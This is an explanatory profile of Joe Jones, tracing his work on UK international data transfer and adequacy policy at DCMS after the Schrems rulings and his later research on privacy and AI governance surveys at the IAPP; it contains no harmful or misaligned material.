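# Joe Jones: from UK data transfer policy to research director at the IAPP

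## Early career and the rules on sending personal data abroad

Joe Jones is a British lawyer and former senior civil servant. Since January 2023 he has been director of research and insights at the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), a not-for-profit body for people who work in privacy and AI governance (the rules, roles and checks for managing the AI an organisation builds or uses). He began his career as a trainee solicitor at the American law firm Covington & Burling in 2014, and later spent about three years in the UK government. There he was deputy head of digital trade policy at the Department for International Trade, then head of data adequacy and deputy director for international data transfers at the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), which was then responsible for data protection policy.

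"Adequacy" and "transfers" are terms from the law on sending personal data from one country to another. In 2015 and again in 2020, the EU's highest court struck down the arrangement under which companies sent data to the United States. Jones's career in data protection took shape around the second ruling.

### Transfers and adequacy

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018, and the UK kept its own version, the UK GDPR, after Brexit. Both restrict international transfers of personal data, which can include giving someone abroad remote access to it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives an example in *Are we making a restricted transfer*. A British business keeps its data on servers in the UK and hires an Indian company for IT support. A transfer takes place when the team in India logs in to do maintenance,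 so the business needs a lawful route for the transfer before it gives the team access.

Without rules on transfers, a company could escape the EU's protections by sending personal data abroad and processing it there, as the Court of Justice of the European Union pointed out in *Maximillian Schrems v Data Protection Commissioner* (2015), known as Schrems I. Enforcement is also harder abroad, because a regulator may be unable to investigate complaints outside its own borders. But the GDPR's preamble treats data flows as necessary for international trade, so the law sets conditions on transfers rather than banning them.

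An adequacy decision is a government-level finding that another country protects personal data well enough for data to flow there freely. It is the easiest condition for a business to meet, because the business does not have to assess the country itself. In the EU, the European Commission makes the finding after examining the country's privacy rules, the rule of law, the independence of the regulator, people's access to the courts, and the powers of police and intelligence agencies to obtain data. Once the Commission has adopted a decision, companies need no further authorisation, and the decision binds national regulators unless the Court of Justice annuls it. The Commission must check from time to time that the finding still holds.

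In Schrems I, the court held that another country's protection of personal data must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. The country's methods may differ, but they must work in practice and provide protection that matches the EU's in substance. Because the test covers a country's whole legal order, including its surveillance law, a complaint about a social network could become a case about American intelligence gathering.

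Where there is no adequacy decision, the exporter has to protect the data itself, usually through standard contractual clauses. As Covington explained in *EU’s Highest Court Hears Case* (2019), these are contract terms approved by the Commission that the exporter signs with the recipient abroad. They oblige both companies to protect the data and give rights to the people it concerns, but they don't bind foreign intelligence agencies, which are not parties to the contract. The exporter therefore also has to carry out what the ICO calls a transfer risk assessment, which checks before any data is sent whether the law at the destination would let the recipient comply with the clauses.

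A few exceptions allow transfers with neither kind of cover. According to *New ICO guidance on Transfer Risk Assessments*, a summary by the law firm Foot Anstey, the ICO thinks these exceptions are unlikely to be proportionate unless the transfers are occasional, low-risk and involve small amounts of data.

### Schrems I and Schrems II

Maximillian Schrems, an Austrian privacy activist, had used Facebook since 2008. Facebook's Irish company passed his data to servers in the United States, and he complained to the Irish Data Protection Commissioner that American law did not protect the data from US authorities. The regulator rejected his complaint because the European Commission had found in 2000 that US companies offered adequate protection if they signed up to a set of principles called Safe Harbour.

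On 6 October 2015 the Court of Justice disagreed, holding that a regulator must examine such a complaint even where an adequacy decision exists, although only the court can annul the decision. It then annulled Safe Harbour. Companies certified their own compliance with the Safe Harbour principles, but had to set them aside wherever they conflicted with national security requirements. The principles did not apply to US public authorities. The Commission had not found that US law limited the resulting interference with people's rights, or that people had an effective legal remedy against it.

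Schrems filed a reformulated complaint that December. The argument was now about the standard contractual clauses, which Facebook relied on for a large part of its transfers. The Irish commissioner broadly agreed with him that US law was deficient and thought the clauses did not fix the problem. She had no power to strike them down, so she went to the Irish High Court, which referred 11 questions to the Court of Justice. Before the case reached that court, the Commission replaced Safe Harbour with a second arrangement, the EU-US Privacy Shield.

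Fifteen judges heard the case, Schrems II, on 9 July 2019. According to Covington's account of the day, the Irish regulator wanted the court to invalidate the clauses for transfers to the United States, but Schrems argued that the clauses could stand and that the regulator should use her existing power to stop Facebook's transfers. Facebook, the US government, the Commission and several member states, including the UK, also defended the clauses. They argued mainly that the clauses exist for countries the Commission has not approved. The clauses would serve no purpose if the Commission had to vet each country's surveillance law first, so the exporter should do the checking. Several governments added that the court should not hold foreign states to a stricter standard on national security than it applies to EU members.

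The court largely accepted the argument about the exporter's role, which placed some burdens on exporters. In *Data Protection Commissioner v Facebook Ireland Ltd, Maximillian Schrems* (16 July 2020), it upheld the clauses. Because they are not specific to any country, the Commission did not have to assess one before issuing them. But data sent under the clauses must receive essentially equivalent protection, as it must under an adequacy decision. The exporter and recipient must verify this before any transfer and add safeguards where the clauses fall short. If they cannot provide that protection, the exporter must stop, and if it does not, the regulator must intervene.

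The court also struck down Privacy Shield in the same judgment. According to its summary, *The Court of Justice invalidates Decision 2016/1250* (2020), it did so because US surveillance programmes were not limited to what was strictly necessary and people in the EU had no rights they could enforce against the American authorities in court. The Ombudsperson created to hear their complaints also lacked guarantees of independence and could not bind the intelligence services.

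Schrems II left private companies to judge the surveillance law of foreign states, a task the Commission had already got wrong twice for the United States. The EU-US Data Privacy Framework, the third such arrangement, has since replaced Privacy Shield. It relies on changes in US law, including a new court to review complaints about surveillance. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged the framework, but the EU's lower court, the General Court, dismissed his case on 3 September 2025 (EU Law Analysis, 2025). The dispute has since gone to the Court of Justice. In *Protecting privacy as a fundamental right while supporting transatlantic data flows*, Palmer and Benn (2026), both Microsoft executives, announced that the company had won permission to intervene on the Commission's side.

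### A London firm and an American cloud provider

Suppose a small accountancy firm in London signs a contract with an American cloud company to store its client files. The rules on sending personal data abroad apply even if the American company's UK subsidiary actually receives the files. Under the ICO's current guidance, a British business should treat the data as going to the foreign company it signs with, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Major update to ICO international transfers guidance*.

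The UK has made only a partial adequacy decision for the United States, covering data sent under the UK extension to the Data Privacy Framework, according to WiredGov's *ICO publishes update to government on economic growth commitments*. If the provider has signed up to that extension, the firm confirms this and can upload its files without a special transfer contract or a risk assessment. The rest of the UK GDPR still applies.

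If the provider has not signed up, the firm has to arrange its own safeguards. Since 21 March 2022 it has been able to use either the ICO's International Data Transfer Agreement or the EU's standard contractual clauses with a UK addendum. It must also do the risk assessment, which covers whether American authorities could demand the files and what the clients could do about it. An accountancy firm is poorly placed to judge this. If the risk is too high, the firm needs extra safeguards or a different provider. An adequacy decision spares every firm in the same position from doing this work separately, which is much of the practical case for the work Jones went on to lead.

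### Two approvals after Brexit

After Brexit, the EU and the UK each had to make their own adequacy decisions. The EU had to decide whether to approve the UK so that personal data could keep flowing there from the EU. The Commission approved the UK in June 2021, just before a deadline at the end of that month, according to ITPro's *Your ultimate guide to the UK’s International Data Transfer Agreement (IDTA)*. It has since renewed its approval. The UK had to decide which countries to approve so that data could flow to them from the UK. The EU's approval of a country does not determine whether the UK approves it, and a company exporting data from France cannot rely on a UK adequacy decision.

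The UK's approvals of other countries and the EU's approval of the UK affect each other. The GDPR requires that personal data stay protected in onward transfers, where it goes from the EU to one country and from there to another. If the UK approved a country with weak safeguards, EU data could reach that country through the UK, and the Commission would have reason to review its approval of the UK. British officials choosing partners therefore had to consider how the Commission might respond.

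The wording of the UK and EU legal tests now also differs. The ICO's guidance, *How do we comply with the transfer rules*, describes the UK standard as protection "not materially lower" than under UK law, while the EU requires essential equivalence. The ICO previously used the phrase "sufficiently similar". The law firm Kennedys, in *The ICO's 2026 updated international transfer guidance*, traces the new "data protection test" to the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which Parliament passed after Jones had left government.

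### From Oxford to DCMS

Jones took a BA in jurisprudence, Oxford's name for its law degree, and then the Legal Practice Course, the vocational stage for solicitors, at the University of Law. His official IAPP biography, *Joe Jones*, lists both but gives no dates. He joined Covington in 2014, according to the National Law Review's *Joseph Jones*. He qualified into the firm's technology and media group and advised technology, pharmaceutical and media companies on data protection, cybersecurity, copyright, trademarks and e-commerce. He worked in both the London and Brussels practices, according to the IAPP (2023).

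Jones has described his move into privacy as something of an accident. He told AdExchanger, an advertising trade publication, in *Noodling The Nuances Of Consent With The IAPP’s New Research Director* that in 2018 he was an associate in London working mainly on intellectual property. Then clients, including large technology and media companies, began asking for early advice on a new law called the GDPR, though he recalled that they were "not sure if it's actually got legs". Data protection soon took over his practice, and "that was the end of intellectual property for me", he said.

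Other accounts differ slightly. According to the Serious Privacy podcast's notes for *The Volatile Side of Privacy & Data Protection (with Joe Jones)*, he started in international trade law before the GDPR. The National Law Review profile fits the intellectual property version better, although it lists data protection first among his subjects. The profile is undated, so we can't tell from it when data protection overtook intellectual property in his work.

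A more serious error is AdExchanger's statement that in 2019 Jones helped represent Microsoft in Schrems I, the case that ended Safe Harbour. The court decided Schrems I in October 2015, and the case before it in 2019 was Schrems II. The statement is in the writer's own words, not a quotation from Jones.

Replacing one Schrems case with the other would not correct the sentence, because neither judgment lists Microsoft among the parties. In Schrems I, the court heard Schrems, the Irish regulator, the civil liberties group Digital Rights Ireland, governments and EU institutions, but no companies. Facebook took part in Schrems II, as did two industry bodies, Digitaleurope and the software trade association BSA. Covington represented BSA. Jones is not named in the judgment, which lists BSA's counsel as Bart Van Vooren and Kristof Van Quathem, or in Covington's announcement of the hearing (2019),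 which also credits Lisa Peets, Sam Jungyun Choi and Gemma Nash.

Jones may still have worked on the case, since a firm need not credit every associate who did. *Order of the General Court (Second Chamber)* records that Microsoft applied in December 2016 to intervene in a different action, brought by Digital Rights Ireland, but AdExchanger did not mention that action. It remains unclear which case Jones worked on in 2019, and for which client.

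The dates of his government work are also approximate. AdExchanger reported that he spent three years there, which suggests he arrived around the beginning of 2020, since he started at the IAPP in January 2023. None of his published biographies dates the individual posts, but the trade job came first. By the time Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, published its profile *Joe Jones*, he was at DCMS as head of the team responsible for the UK's future adequacy arrangements. He had advised companies on the transfer rules as a lawyer, and now he worked on which countries the UK should approve. Ministers would soon publish a list of priorities.

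## Running the UK's data adequacy programme at DCMS

On 26 August 2021, ministers published a list of ten places that the UK hoped to approve for data adequacy, along with a mission statement, a call for outside experts and a manual for assessing other countries' data protection. Jones was by then deputy director for international data transfers at DCMS. According to his IAPP biography, his team was responsible for adequacy partnerships, alternative transfer mechanisms such as contracts, and work with international bodies.

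The IAPP interviewed Jones about a week after the announcement and credited "Joe and his colleagues at DCMS" with crafting the strategy. Parts of the strategy were older. DCMS's *Memorandum of Understanding (MoU) on the role of the ICO*, which the Secretary of State and the Information Commissioner signed in December 2020 and January 2021, already divides the work into the same four stages. In March 2021 the data minister, John Whittingdale, promised in *The UK's new, bold approach to international data transfers* to judge countries by outcomes and to expand the list of approved destinations. Jones may have worked on both texts, but his name appears in neither. He can fairly take a share of the credit for designing and running the system, though the Secretary of State made the decisions.

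According to his IAPP biography, Politico named Jones its digital policy "Wonk of the week" in September 2021, the month after the launch, and the fourth most influential "rulemaker" in Europe in 2022.

### How the UK approves a country

The process starts with gatekeeping, when officials consider whether to assess a country at all. They look at the country's trade and diplomatic ties with the UK, take an initial view of its data protection rules, and check whether independent bodies oversee them, according to the UK Government's *The UK approach to international data transfers* (2021). DCMS's impact assessment for the programme, *New Adequacy Assessments Umbrella IA* (2022), shows that they also rate each country's data protection red, amber or green. A country with no data protection law might score red, then move up after passing one and creating a regulator. The Secretary of State agrees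 which countries go forward. Because trade and diplomacy count at this stage, a country with strong privacy law but little trade with the UK could wait a long time.

In the assessment stage, officials gather evidence on the country's law and practice, working with its government and, where appropriate, local lawyers. They record the evidence in a standard questionnaire, the UK Government's *Manual Template*. Its questions cover whether the law protects foreigners as well as citizens, which organisations are exempt, how long anyone may keep personal data, and when data may move on to another country. Several concern the police and intelligence agencies, including who supervises them and how people can seek redress against public authorities. The final part covers enforcement: the regulator's funding, staff numbers and independence, the number and value of fines, and whether people who complain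 get a remedy.

The UK Government's accompanying *Manual Guidance* instructs contributors to leave out personal views and to explain where a source may be biased. In one invented example, a regulator and a campaign group publish conflicting reports on a new law. The contributor should add that the regulator was once accused of favouring the government but has since criticised it often, and that the group has won three court cases and lost one. The government promised to publish the completed manual for each country it approved.

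Jones told the IAPP that no two countries have the same framework and that "adequacy does not require that symmetry in form". Whittingdale had made much the same point in March. The EU's test of essential equivalence also lets countries use different methods, so this position was less of a break with Brussels than it may have sounded.

Officials then send their draft conclusions to the Information Commissioner, include the Commissioner's response in their advice to the Secretary of State, and recommend a decision. The Secretary of State must consult the Commissioner but does not have to agree with the Commissioner.

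If the answer is yes, the procedural stage turns the decision into law. The minister signs regulations and lays them before Parliament, and they normally take effect at least 21 days later. They need no vote in favour, but either House can reject them within 40 days, not counting long recesses. After that, opponents can seek judicial review, and a successful challenge annuls the regulations.

The Commissioner can therefore advise throughout the process but cannot block a decision. Under the DCMS memorandum, the Commissioner's office, the ICO, supplies facts and advice during gatekeeping and assessment, for instance on how well a foreign regulator works. It can also give Parliament an opinion on the process. But DCMS and the ICO agreed to a "no surprises" approach and to keep each other's draft positions confidential. The ICO publishes its opinion only after the minister has made the regulations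 and laid them in Parliament, so the public would probably learn late of any ICO objection to a country.

### The ten priorities

DCMS put six partners first: the United States, Australia, South Korea, Singapore, the Dubai International Financial Centre and Colombia. India, Brazil, Kenya and Indonesia were longer-term priorities. The Dubai centre is a financial district, but British law lets the Secretary of State approve a territory, an economic sector or an international organisation as well as a country. Jones told the IAPP that sectoral decisions could help where a whole country was not yet ready. Because the United States had no federal privacy law, DCMS expected any decision on it to cover only businesses that signed up to a special mechanism.

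Jones said data-enabled services to these destinations were already worth more than £80 billion to the UK economy. Companies were carrying on this trade without adequacy decisions, so the figure explains the government's interest in these markets but doesn't measure how much trade adequacy decisions would add. He declined to give dates for any decision, saying officials could not prejudge the outcome.

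### South Korea, from the list to the statute book

South Korea was the only country to complete all four stages while Jones was at DCMS. It had passed gatekeeping by August 2021, when ministers named it a priority, and the assessment was under way by April 2022. The two governments reached an agreement in principle on 5 July 2022, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Data Protection (Adequacy) ROK Regulations 2022 removing barriers to data transfers*.

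The Secretary of State then consulted the Information Commissioner, concluded that South Korea gave adequate protection for certain transfers, and on 21 November made *The Data Protection (Adequacy) (Republic of Korea) Regulations 2022*. The Secretary of State laid them before Parliament two days later, and a joint committee of both Houses considered them on 7 December. They came into force on 19 December, almost 16 months after the priority list appeared, and British organisations could then start using the decision. UK Parliament's *Data Protection (Adequacy) (Republic of Korea) Regulations 2022* records that the parliamentary procedure ended on 19 January 2023. Jones had left the civil service by then; DCMS lists 31 December 2022 as his last day.

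The EU had approved South Korea a year earlier, in December 2021. The British decision is broader because it also covers personal credit information, as WilmerHale noted in *UK GDPR Restrictions on Personal Data Transfers to South Korea Are Lifted* (2022). A British lender can send a customer's credit record to a Korean partner without the contract it would otherwise need.

In *UK finalises landmark data decision with South Korea*, the government estimated the benefit at £14.8 million a year. The trade association techUK split this into £11 million in lower costs for British businesses and £3.8 million in extra exports in *UK concluded its first data adequacy decision with South Korea* (2022). This is modest for a decision that took well over a year, although the first decision under a new process probably takes longer than later ones.

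### What the department expected to gain

In its April 2022 impact assessment, DCMS had estimated that the whole programme would be worth £450 million a year, within a range of £440 million to £520 million, if the UK approved every country outside the EU that had not scored red. About £360 million of this was money that businesses would no longer spend on standard contractual clauses, and the other £90 million was new export revenue.

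To estimate the contract savings, analysts multiplied the number of businesses sending data outside the EU by the yearly cost of putting clauses in place. They took the cost from an earlier survey, in which companies estimated how long the work took. The analysts priced that time at an administrator's salary plus 22% for overheads, then spread the result over five years, the assumed life of a contract. Very small businesses dominate the result:

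| Size of business | Number sending data outside the EU | Cost per business per year | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 9 staff | 209,185 | £1,403 | £294 million |
| 10 to 49 | 13,391 | £2,635 | £35 million |
| 50 to 249 | 5,901 | £3,026 | £18 million |
| 250 or more | 2,448 | £4,124 | £10 million |

Only 4% of the smallest businesses send data outside the EU, against 31% of the largest, but there are 5.7 million businesses in the smallest group, so most of the programme's estimated value depends on what a small company spends on paperwork. Officials and a government data protection lawyer who checked these costs thought they were probably too low. Other choices push the total up. The analysts could not remove red-rated countries from the contract savings, and they accepted that cautious companies might keep their contract clauses even after a country was approved.

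The export figure has weaker support. DCMS started with £220 billion of exports and assumed that 14% depended on data transfers, which gave about £30 billion. It then assumed that the cost of the clauses was reducing these exports by 0.3%, or £90 million. The 0.3% came from earlier work on how exports to the EU would change if the UK left without an EU adequacy decision. That work modelled British companies receiving data from the EU, but the new programme concerned sending data to the rest of the world. DCMS acknowledged that it lacked the evidence to distinguish between the two directions.

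A separate trade model estimated that approving just six of the priority countries would increase exports by much more, between £598 million and £1.06 billion, depending on how many approved the UK in return. This estimate was for five years or more ahead and allowed trading patterns to change, while the £90 million estimate took existing trade as fixed. Even so, the size of the gap suggests that the trade effect was highly uncertain.

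DCMS did not estimate the monetary cost of lost privacy or online harm, but said the assessment process would partly reduce these risks. It said learning about a new decision would cost businesses very little. It also treated the government's own costs as negligible, since they amounted to the pay of Jones's team, which it described as "a small team of Civil Servants".

The Regulatory Policy Committee, the government's independent reviewer of impact assessments, rated the document fit for purpose but its treatment of wider impacts weak. In its opinion, *Data Adequacy Assessments Umbrella IA* (2022), the committee told DCMS to consider unintended effects on consumers and found no evidence for the claim that an adequacy decision would encourage more businesses to send data or trade abroad. In DCMS's own survey, 92% of businesses that did not exchange data internationally said they had no need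 to, which gives reason to doubt the claim.

### Contracts, experts and other governments

Adequacy would not cover every country, and Jones's remit included the alternatives. The ICO drafted one of them, the International Data Transfer Agreement, which the Secretary of State laid before Parliament in February 2022. Jones told the IAPP that the government also wanted to use certification schemes and codes of conduct more, and that different countries' tools should work with one another.

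The government set up the International Data Transfers Expert Council in January 2022 to give it independent advice. Jones had said that members would come from universities, industry and civil society. When the government announced the first meeting, the members it named included Google, Mastercard and Microsoft, which all gain from easier transfers. According to Burges Salmon's *UK Government launches International Data Transfer Expert Council*, the council was to meet every quarter and cover future adequacy partners, new transfer tools, and trust between governments over access to data for policing and national security. Jones spoke about its work at the IAPP's Global Privacy Summit that year. The council published its report, *Towards a sustainable multilateral and universal solution for international data transfers*, after a new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had taken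 over from DCMS.

Jones also described two sets of international talks. During its G7 presidency in 2021, the UK secured agreement on a plan for "Data Free Flow with Trust", which aimed to keep data moving between countries while protecting it. The plan covered laws that force companies to store data locally, cooperation between regulators, data sharing in priority sectors, and government access to data. At the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, the UK was helping to write common principles on when police and intelligence agencies may obtain personal data from companies. The EU's court had struck down two arrangements for transferring data to the US largely over such access, so agreed principles could have made later approvals easier to defend. The OECD talks had reportedly stalled, and Jones conceded that consensus was hard to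 reach.

### The risk to the EU's approval

The UK began choosing partners only weeks after the EU had approved the UK itself, and a poor choice could put that approval at risk because EU data sent to the UK could be passed on to the new partner. The EU had already warned that it was prepared to withdraw its approval if British law moved too far from its own, according to Inside Privacy's *Data divergence a Brexit dividend*. Data-enabled trade between the UK and the EU was at stake, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Written Evidence (DAT0013)* later valued it at £161 billion in 2022.

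In *The three deaths of EU-UK data adequacy*, a paper for the Centre for European Reform, Meyers and Mortera-Martinez (2021) thought free data flows between the EU and the UK were unlikely to last. They pointed to the UK government's plans to rewrite data protection law and its choice of John Edwards, New Zealand's privacy commissioner, to run the ICO. New Zealand had kept EU approval with laws less strict than the GDPR in several respects. They took the appointment as a sign that the UK wanted to move as far from EU law as it could without losing its own approval.

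The government replied that its plans gave "no grounds whatsoever" for the EU to revoke the decision. That reply was about changes to domestic law, so it did not directly address the worry about onward transfers. Jones said that assessing new partners for high standards would take precedence over speed. He also discussed the differences between the two systems with Bruno Gencarelli, who led the Commission's work on international data flows, on a panel that Global Data Review covered.

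The list of approved countries is better evidence than either statement. Every country on it also has an EU adequacy decision, as the UK Government points out in its mission statement. The decisions do not match exactly, since the UK's decision on South Korea covers credit information and the EU's does not. But the Commission has renewed its approval of the UK, and the prediction of a breakdown has so far been wrong. The harder test would be the UK approving a country that the EU had not.

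### Two decisions from ten priorities

By February 2026, only two of the ten priorities, South Korea and (in part) the United States, had British adequacy decisions. Australia, Singapore, the Dubai financial centre, Colombia and all four longer-term partners still had none. Nearly every other approval on the government's list dates from December 2020, when the UK carried over those it had applied as part of the EU system.

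It is hard to say why the rest have stalled. The Secretary of State can pause or suspend work on a country that officials judge will not pass, and DCMS said in 2022 that it would not announce such decisions. An outsider can't tell whether Colombia failed, was given lower priority or is still under assessment.

The government laid the regulations for its US adequacy decision in September 2023, nine months after Jones left. By then it was calling such decisions "data bridges". British businesses could use the UK-US data bridge from 12 October, according to Walker Morris' *Technology & Digital round-up* (2023), which also told clients to check the government's advice on sending sensitive data. As DCMS had expected, the bridge covers only American organisations that sign up.

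Building the bridge as an extension of the EU-US Data Privacy Framework saved the UK from negotiating a separate scheme, but it ties the British arrangement to a European one. Ashurst's *Data Bytes 40* (2023) reported that legal challenges to the framework had begun in the same month. The EU's court cannot annul British regulations, but if it struck down the framework, the UK would have an extension to a scheme that no longer worked for the EU. Ministers would then have to decide whether the American protections were adequate on their own.

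Parliament has since changed the test for approving a country. When Jones's team designed the process, the test was whether a transfer would undermine the protection people had under the UK GDPR. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, ministers instead compare the country's standard of protection directly with the UK's. The standard must be "not materially lower", which leaves room for some shortfall. Exporters apply the same test when they assess the risk of sending data to a country that ministers have not approved. How far the test departs from essential equivalence will depend on which countries ministers approve under it.

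The mission statement also calls for a review of each approved country at least every four years, which set a deadline of 31 December 2024 for those approved in 2020. The government said it expected to miss the deadline, and it had published no results by February 2026. These countries keep their status in the meantime, so businesses are relying on EU judgments, some made long before Brexit.

On 15 July 2026 the government opened a wider examination with *Data flows you can trust* (2026), a call for evidence that ran until 9 September. The government asked businesses and the public how they use the transfer rules, whether the requirements match the risks, and whether more partial approvals would help where a full one is not possible. Five years after the launch, 31% of businesses that send personal data abroad and have formal safeguards said they used adequacy decisions. More of them, 43%,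 said they used the EU's standard clauses with the British addendum, the kind of contract that adequacy was meant to spare them.

The government also asked about matters that barely featured in 2021, including tighter controls on some British datasets and whether it should take a clearer position on data "sovereignty", meaning how much control a country keeps over its data. It promised that any new policy would consider the need to keep data moving freely between the UK and the EU.

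## The move to the IAPP and what its research team does

Jones left the civil service on 31 December 2022 and joined the IAPP the next day. The UK's business appointment rules require departments to check whether an official's new job could look like a reward for past favours or give the employer an unfair advantage through the official's inside knowledge or contacts. If they see a risk, they can impose a waiting period or other conditions. DCMS approved Jones's appointment without conditions. Its published record gives no reasons, so it is unclear how it weighed the fact that many IAPP members work for companies with an interest in the transfer rules he had worked on.

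In autumn 2024, on a podcast by the American privacy consultancy Red Clover Advisors, Jones joked that he "became a transfer" when he moved from the UK to the association's American headquarters. He also said he had been "quite heavily involved" in both Schrems cases as a lawyer, though he did not name a client. Shortly before the 2016 referendum on leaving the EU, he had written a law review article on what the UK might do about data transfers, and he thought it had helped bring him into government.

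According to its own undated description, the IAPP was founded in 2000 and has more than 70,000 members in 100 countries. It charges for membership, training, certification and conferences. One of its certifications, the AI Governance Professional (AIGP), is for people doing the kind of work Jones's team now studies.

### From privacy law to AI governance

The IAPP announced Jones's appointment in January 2023. He was to lead the research team, set its direction and help produce practical material on privacy law, data protection management and privacy engineering. The announcement did not mention AI. He was also to keep in touch with privacy leaders in business, government, universities and civil society.

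The IAPP's list of Jones's contributions shows that his work has increasingly covered AI, though his official biography still describes the job in almost the same words. In his first months he wrote about GDPR enforcement, the UK's proposed data protection reforms and an Irish decision on data transfers. Later in 2023 he chaired a conference session on regulating AI. In 2024 he contributed to a report on AI governance in practice and an article on its overlap with privacy. By 2025 he was working on the EU AI Act (the EU's main law on AI), a guide to AI policy in the UK and a web conference on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

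He also kept working on data transfers. At the IAPP's European congress in 2025, he chaired one session on EU transfers and another on when data still counts as personal after a company has replaced people's names with codes. In the 2024 podcast, he said he mostly wrote about European, British and transatlantic issues.

The association was broadening its focus at the same time. It called itself an "information privacy community" when it hired Jones, but by September 2024 it said it also served AI governance and "digital responsibility" professionals. Its main American conference, the Global Privacy Summit, became the Global Summit in 2026. Jones spoke on stage there with Prince Harry, whose speech, the IAPP reported, was about the effects of social media and technology on society. The wider scope of Jones's work therefore reflects his employer's plans at least as much as his own interests.

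The IAPP's AI Governance Center has its own managing director, Ashley Casovan, so Jones does not run all of the association's work on AI. Casovan signed the IAPP's AI Governance Skills Framework in September 2026. Jim Dempsey leads a separate Cybersecurity Law Center. Jones was still research and insights director on 21 September 2026, when the IAPP published *RegTech Report 2026*, a study of compliance software that he produced with Saz Kanthasamy, the IAPP's principal researcher for privacy management.

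### Digital entropy and three ways to organise

Much of the team's recent work is about how companies cope with several kinds of digital regulation at once. The IAPP (2024) called the problem "digital entropy" in the first edition of its Organizational Digital Governance Report. In *Digital governance in 2026*, LaLonde (2026) defined it as the chaos that emerges when technology outpaces the frameworks for managing it.

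Jones explained on the podcast that companies face a growing number of laws on privacy, AI, cybersecurity and online content, which overlap and may conflict. Companies must also decide which of their staff will deal with these laws. He took the name from physics, where entropy measures disorder and never falls in an isolated system. He acknowledged that the comparison is imperfect, because companies can restore some order.

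To see how they might do this, the IAPP interviewed more than 20 senior decision-makers and described three models, which Kanthasamy later summarised in *The increasing need to address digital governance*. Suppose an online shop wants to add an AI chatbot for its customers. In the "analog" model, the privacy team checks how the chatbot uses customer data and the security team tests it separately, each alongside its existing duties. In the "augmented" model, the shop keeps both teams but adds a committee that applies common rules and reaches a joint decision. In the "aligned" model, the shop has combined these structures, perhaps under one senior executive, and the chatbot goes through a single review.

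Each model has its problems. Jones said the number of committees had surprised him, and one company felt it was drowning in them. The aligned model needs people who understand privacy, security, AI and content moderation, and he doubted such "unicorns" existed. Companies were mostly giving the extra work to existing staff instead. In the 2024 survey, 69% of chief privacy officers had taken on AI governance. Jones also said that just over 80% of senior privacy leaders had gained duties beyond privacy, although the IAPP's press release gives that figure for privacy teams.

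Kanthasamy wrote that whether a company should aim for the aligned model depends on the type of organisation, what its leaders want and what its competitors are doing. Jones told listeners who were looking to the report for a solution to "pause", because companies' structures were fluid and their approaches imperfect. But the IAPP's 2025 infographic puts the models on a scale from "less mature" to "more mature", which makes the aligned model look like the goal.

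### What the surveys found

*Organizational Digital Governance Report 2025* (Jones, Kanthasamy and LaLonde, 2025) used a 74-question survey to find out how far companies had got. According to the IAPP's summary, 35% of organisations were analog, 48% augmented and 17% aligned. Months earlier, Jones had said that the "vast majority" were analog and very few were aligned. The gap is more likely to come from a difference in what was measured than from quick reorganisation, since Jones also said that such changes take years. His estimate drew on the earlier research, whereas the survey asked people to describe their own employers.

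In the same survey, nine in ten respondents thought regulation helped organisations use data and achieve business results, and only 1% thought that having no regulation would do most for digital innovation. Half thought senior leaders did not understand how governance staff could help a business grow. The IAPP also reported that 87% of organisations would keep investing in digital governance even if governments deregulated, but this was a prediction by people whose budgets depend on that investment.

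The main study on AI is the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Sentinella, Fuelle and colleagues, 2025), which the IAPP published with Credo AI, a company that sells AI governance software. Richard Sentinella of the AI Governance Center and Evi Fuelle of Credo AI signed the executive summary. Jones signed the foreword with Fuelle and is one of four listed contributors. Of the organisations surveyed, 77% were working on AI governance, including 30% of those not yet using AI. Privacy teams had the main responsibility for AI governance in 22% of organisations, and legal and compliance teams in another 22%. 64% of respondents said their AI governance budgets were too small, and 18% said they were sufficient.

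Only 10 of the 671 respondents, or 1.5%, said their organisation would need no additional AI governance staff in the next year, but this is weak evidence of new jobs. The full report, the IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025), found that only 8% were recruiting an AI governance professional at the time, and it gave no indication that teams would grow much in 2025. Organisations expected to need an average of 9.8 people to "task" with AI governance, but many of these could be existing employees who take on the work alongside their other duties.

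The study also found that 67% of respondents were confident of complying with the EU AI Act where the privacy team led AI governance, against 52% overall. That doesn't show that privacy teams do the job better, because the survey measured confidence rather than compliance, and many respondents work in privacy, so some were judging their own team. The report acknowledges that its data cannot show whether companies adopt AI or AI governance first. But it also suggests that appointing senior managers "leads to fewer issues" with AI, which a single survey can't establish.

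The *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26* (Kanthasamy and Jones, 2025) included AI governance salaries for the first time. The median salary was $169,700 for people working in both privacy and AI governance, $151,800 for those only in AI governance and $123,000 for those only in privacy. Location may explain part of these gaps, since the median base salary was $190,000 in North America and $112,000 in Europe.

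The same caution applies to certificates. The IAPP announced in an infographic that holders of its AIGP certificate earn 26% more than people with no certification. An American technology lawyer with the certificate may earn more than an uncertified privacy officer in Spain for reasons unrelated to certification. At least 77% of respondents held an IAPP certificate, so the group without any certificate can't have been much larger than 370 people. The report says that its results are not meant to prove cause and effect, a caveat missing from the infographic, but then concludes that staff with additional qualifications "tend to be more valuable".

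The team also asks what worries people in these jobs. In the IAPP's *Navigate* (2025), its Digital Risk Index for that year, 58% of respondents selected privacy risks, 54% selected AI making harmful outcomes more likely or worse, and 51% selected dependence on outside suppliers. In *Navigate* (2026), political pressure to give governance a lower priority came first with 24%, followed by AI with 23% and fragmented rules with 22%. Disruption to cross-border data flows was tenth with 17%. Brandon LaLonde, an analyst in the research team, is the only credited contributor to the 2026 edition.

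Respondents chose fewer risks in 2026 than in 2025, so the lower figure for AI doesn't show that concern about it more than halved. In 2026 each respondent chose three risks from a list of 22. The percentages for the top ten risks in 2025 add up to 445%, so respondents must have chosen more than four each on average. Even the rankings are hard to compare, because a risk that many people would include in a long list may not make their top three. The gaps in 2026 are also small. With about 600 respondents, a result of 24% has a margin of error of more than three percentage points either way, even if the sample is random.

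### Who answers, and what the IAPP sells

None of these samples is random. The IAPP invites people to take part, and those who are interested enough respond.

| Study | Published by | Respondents | Countries and territories | Fieldwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
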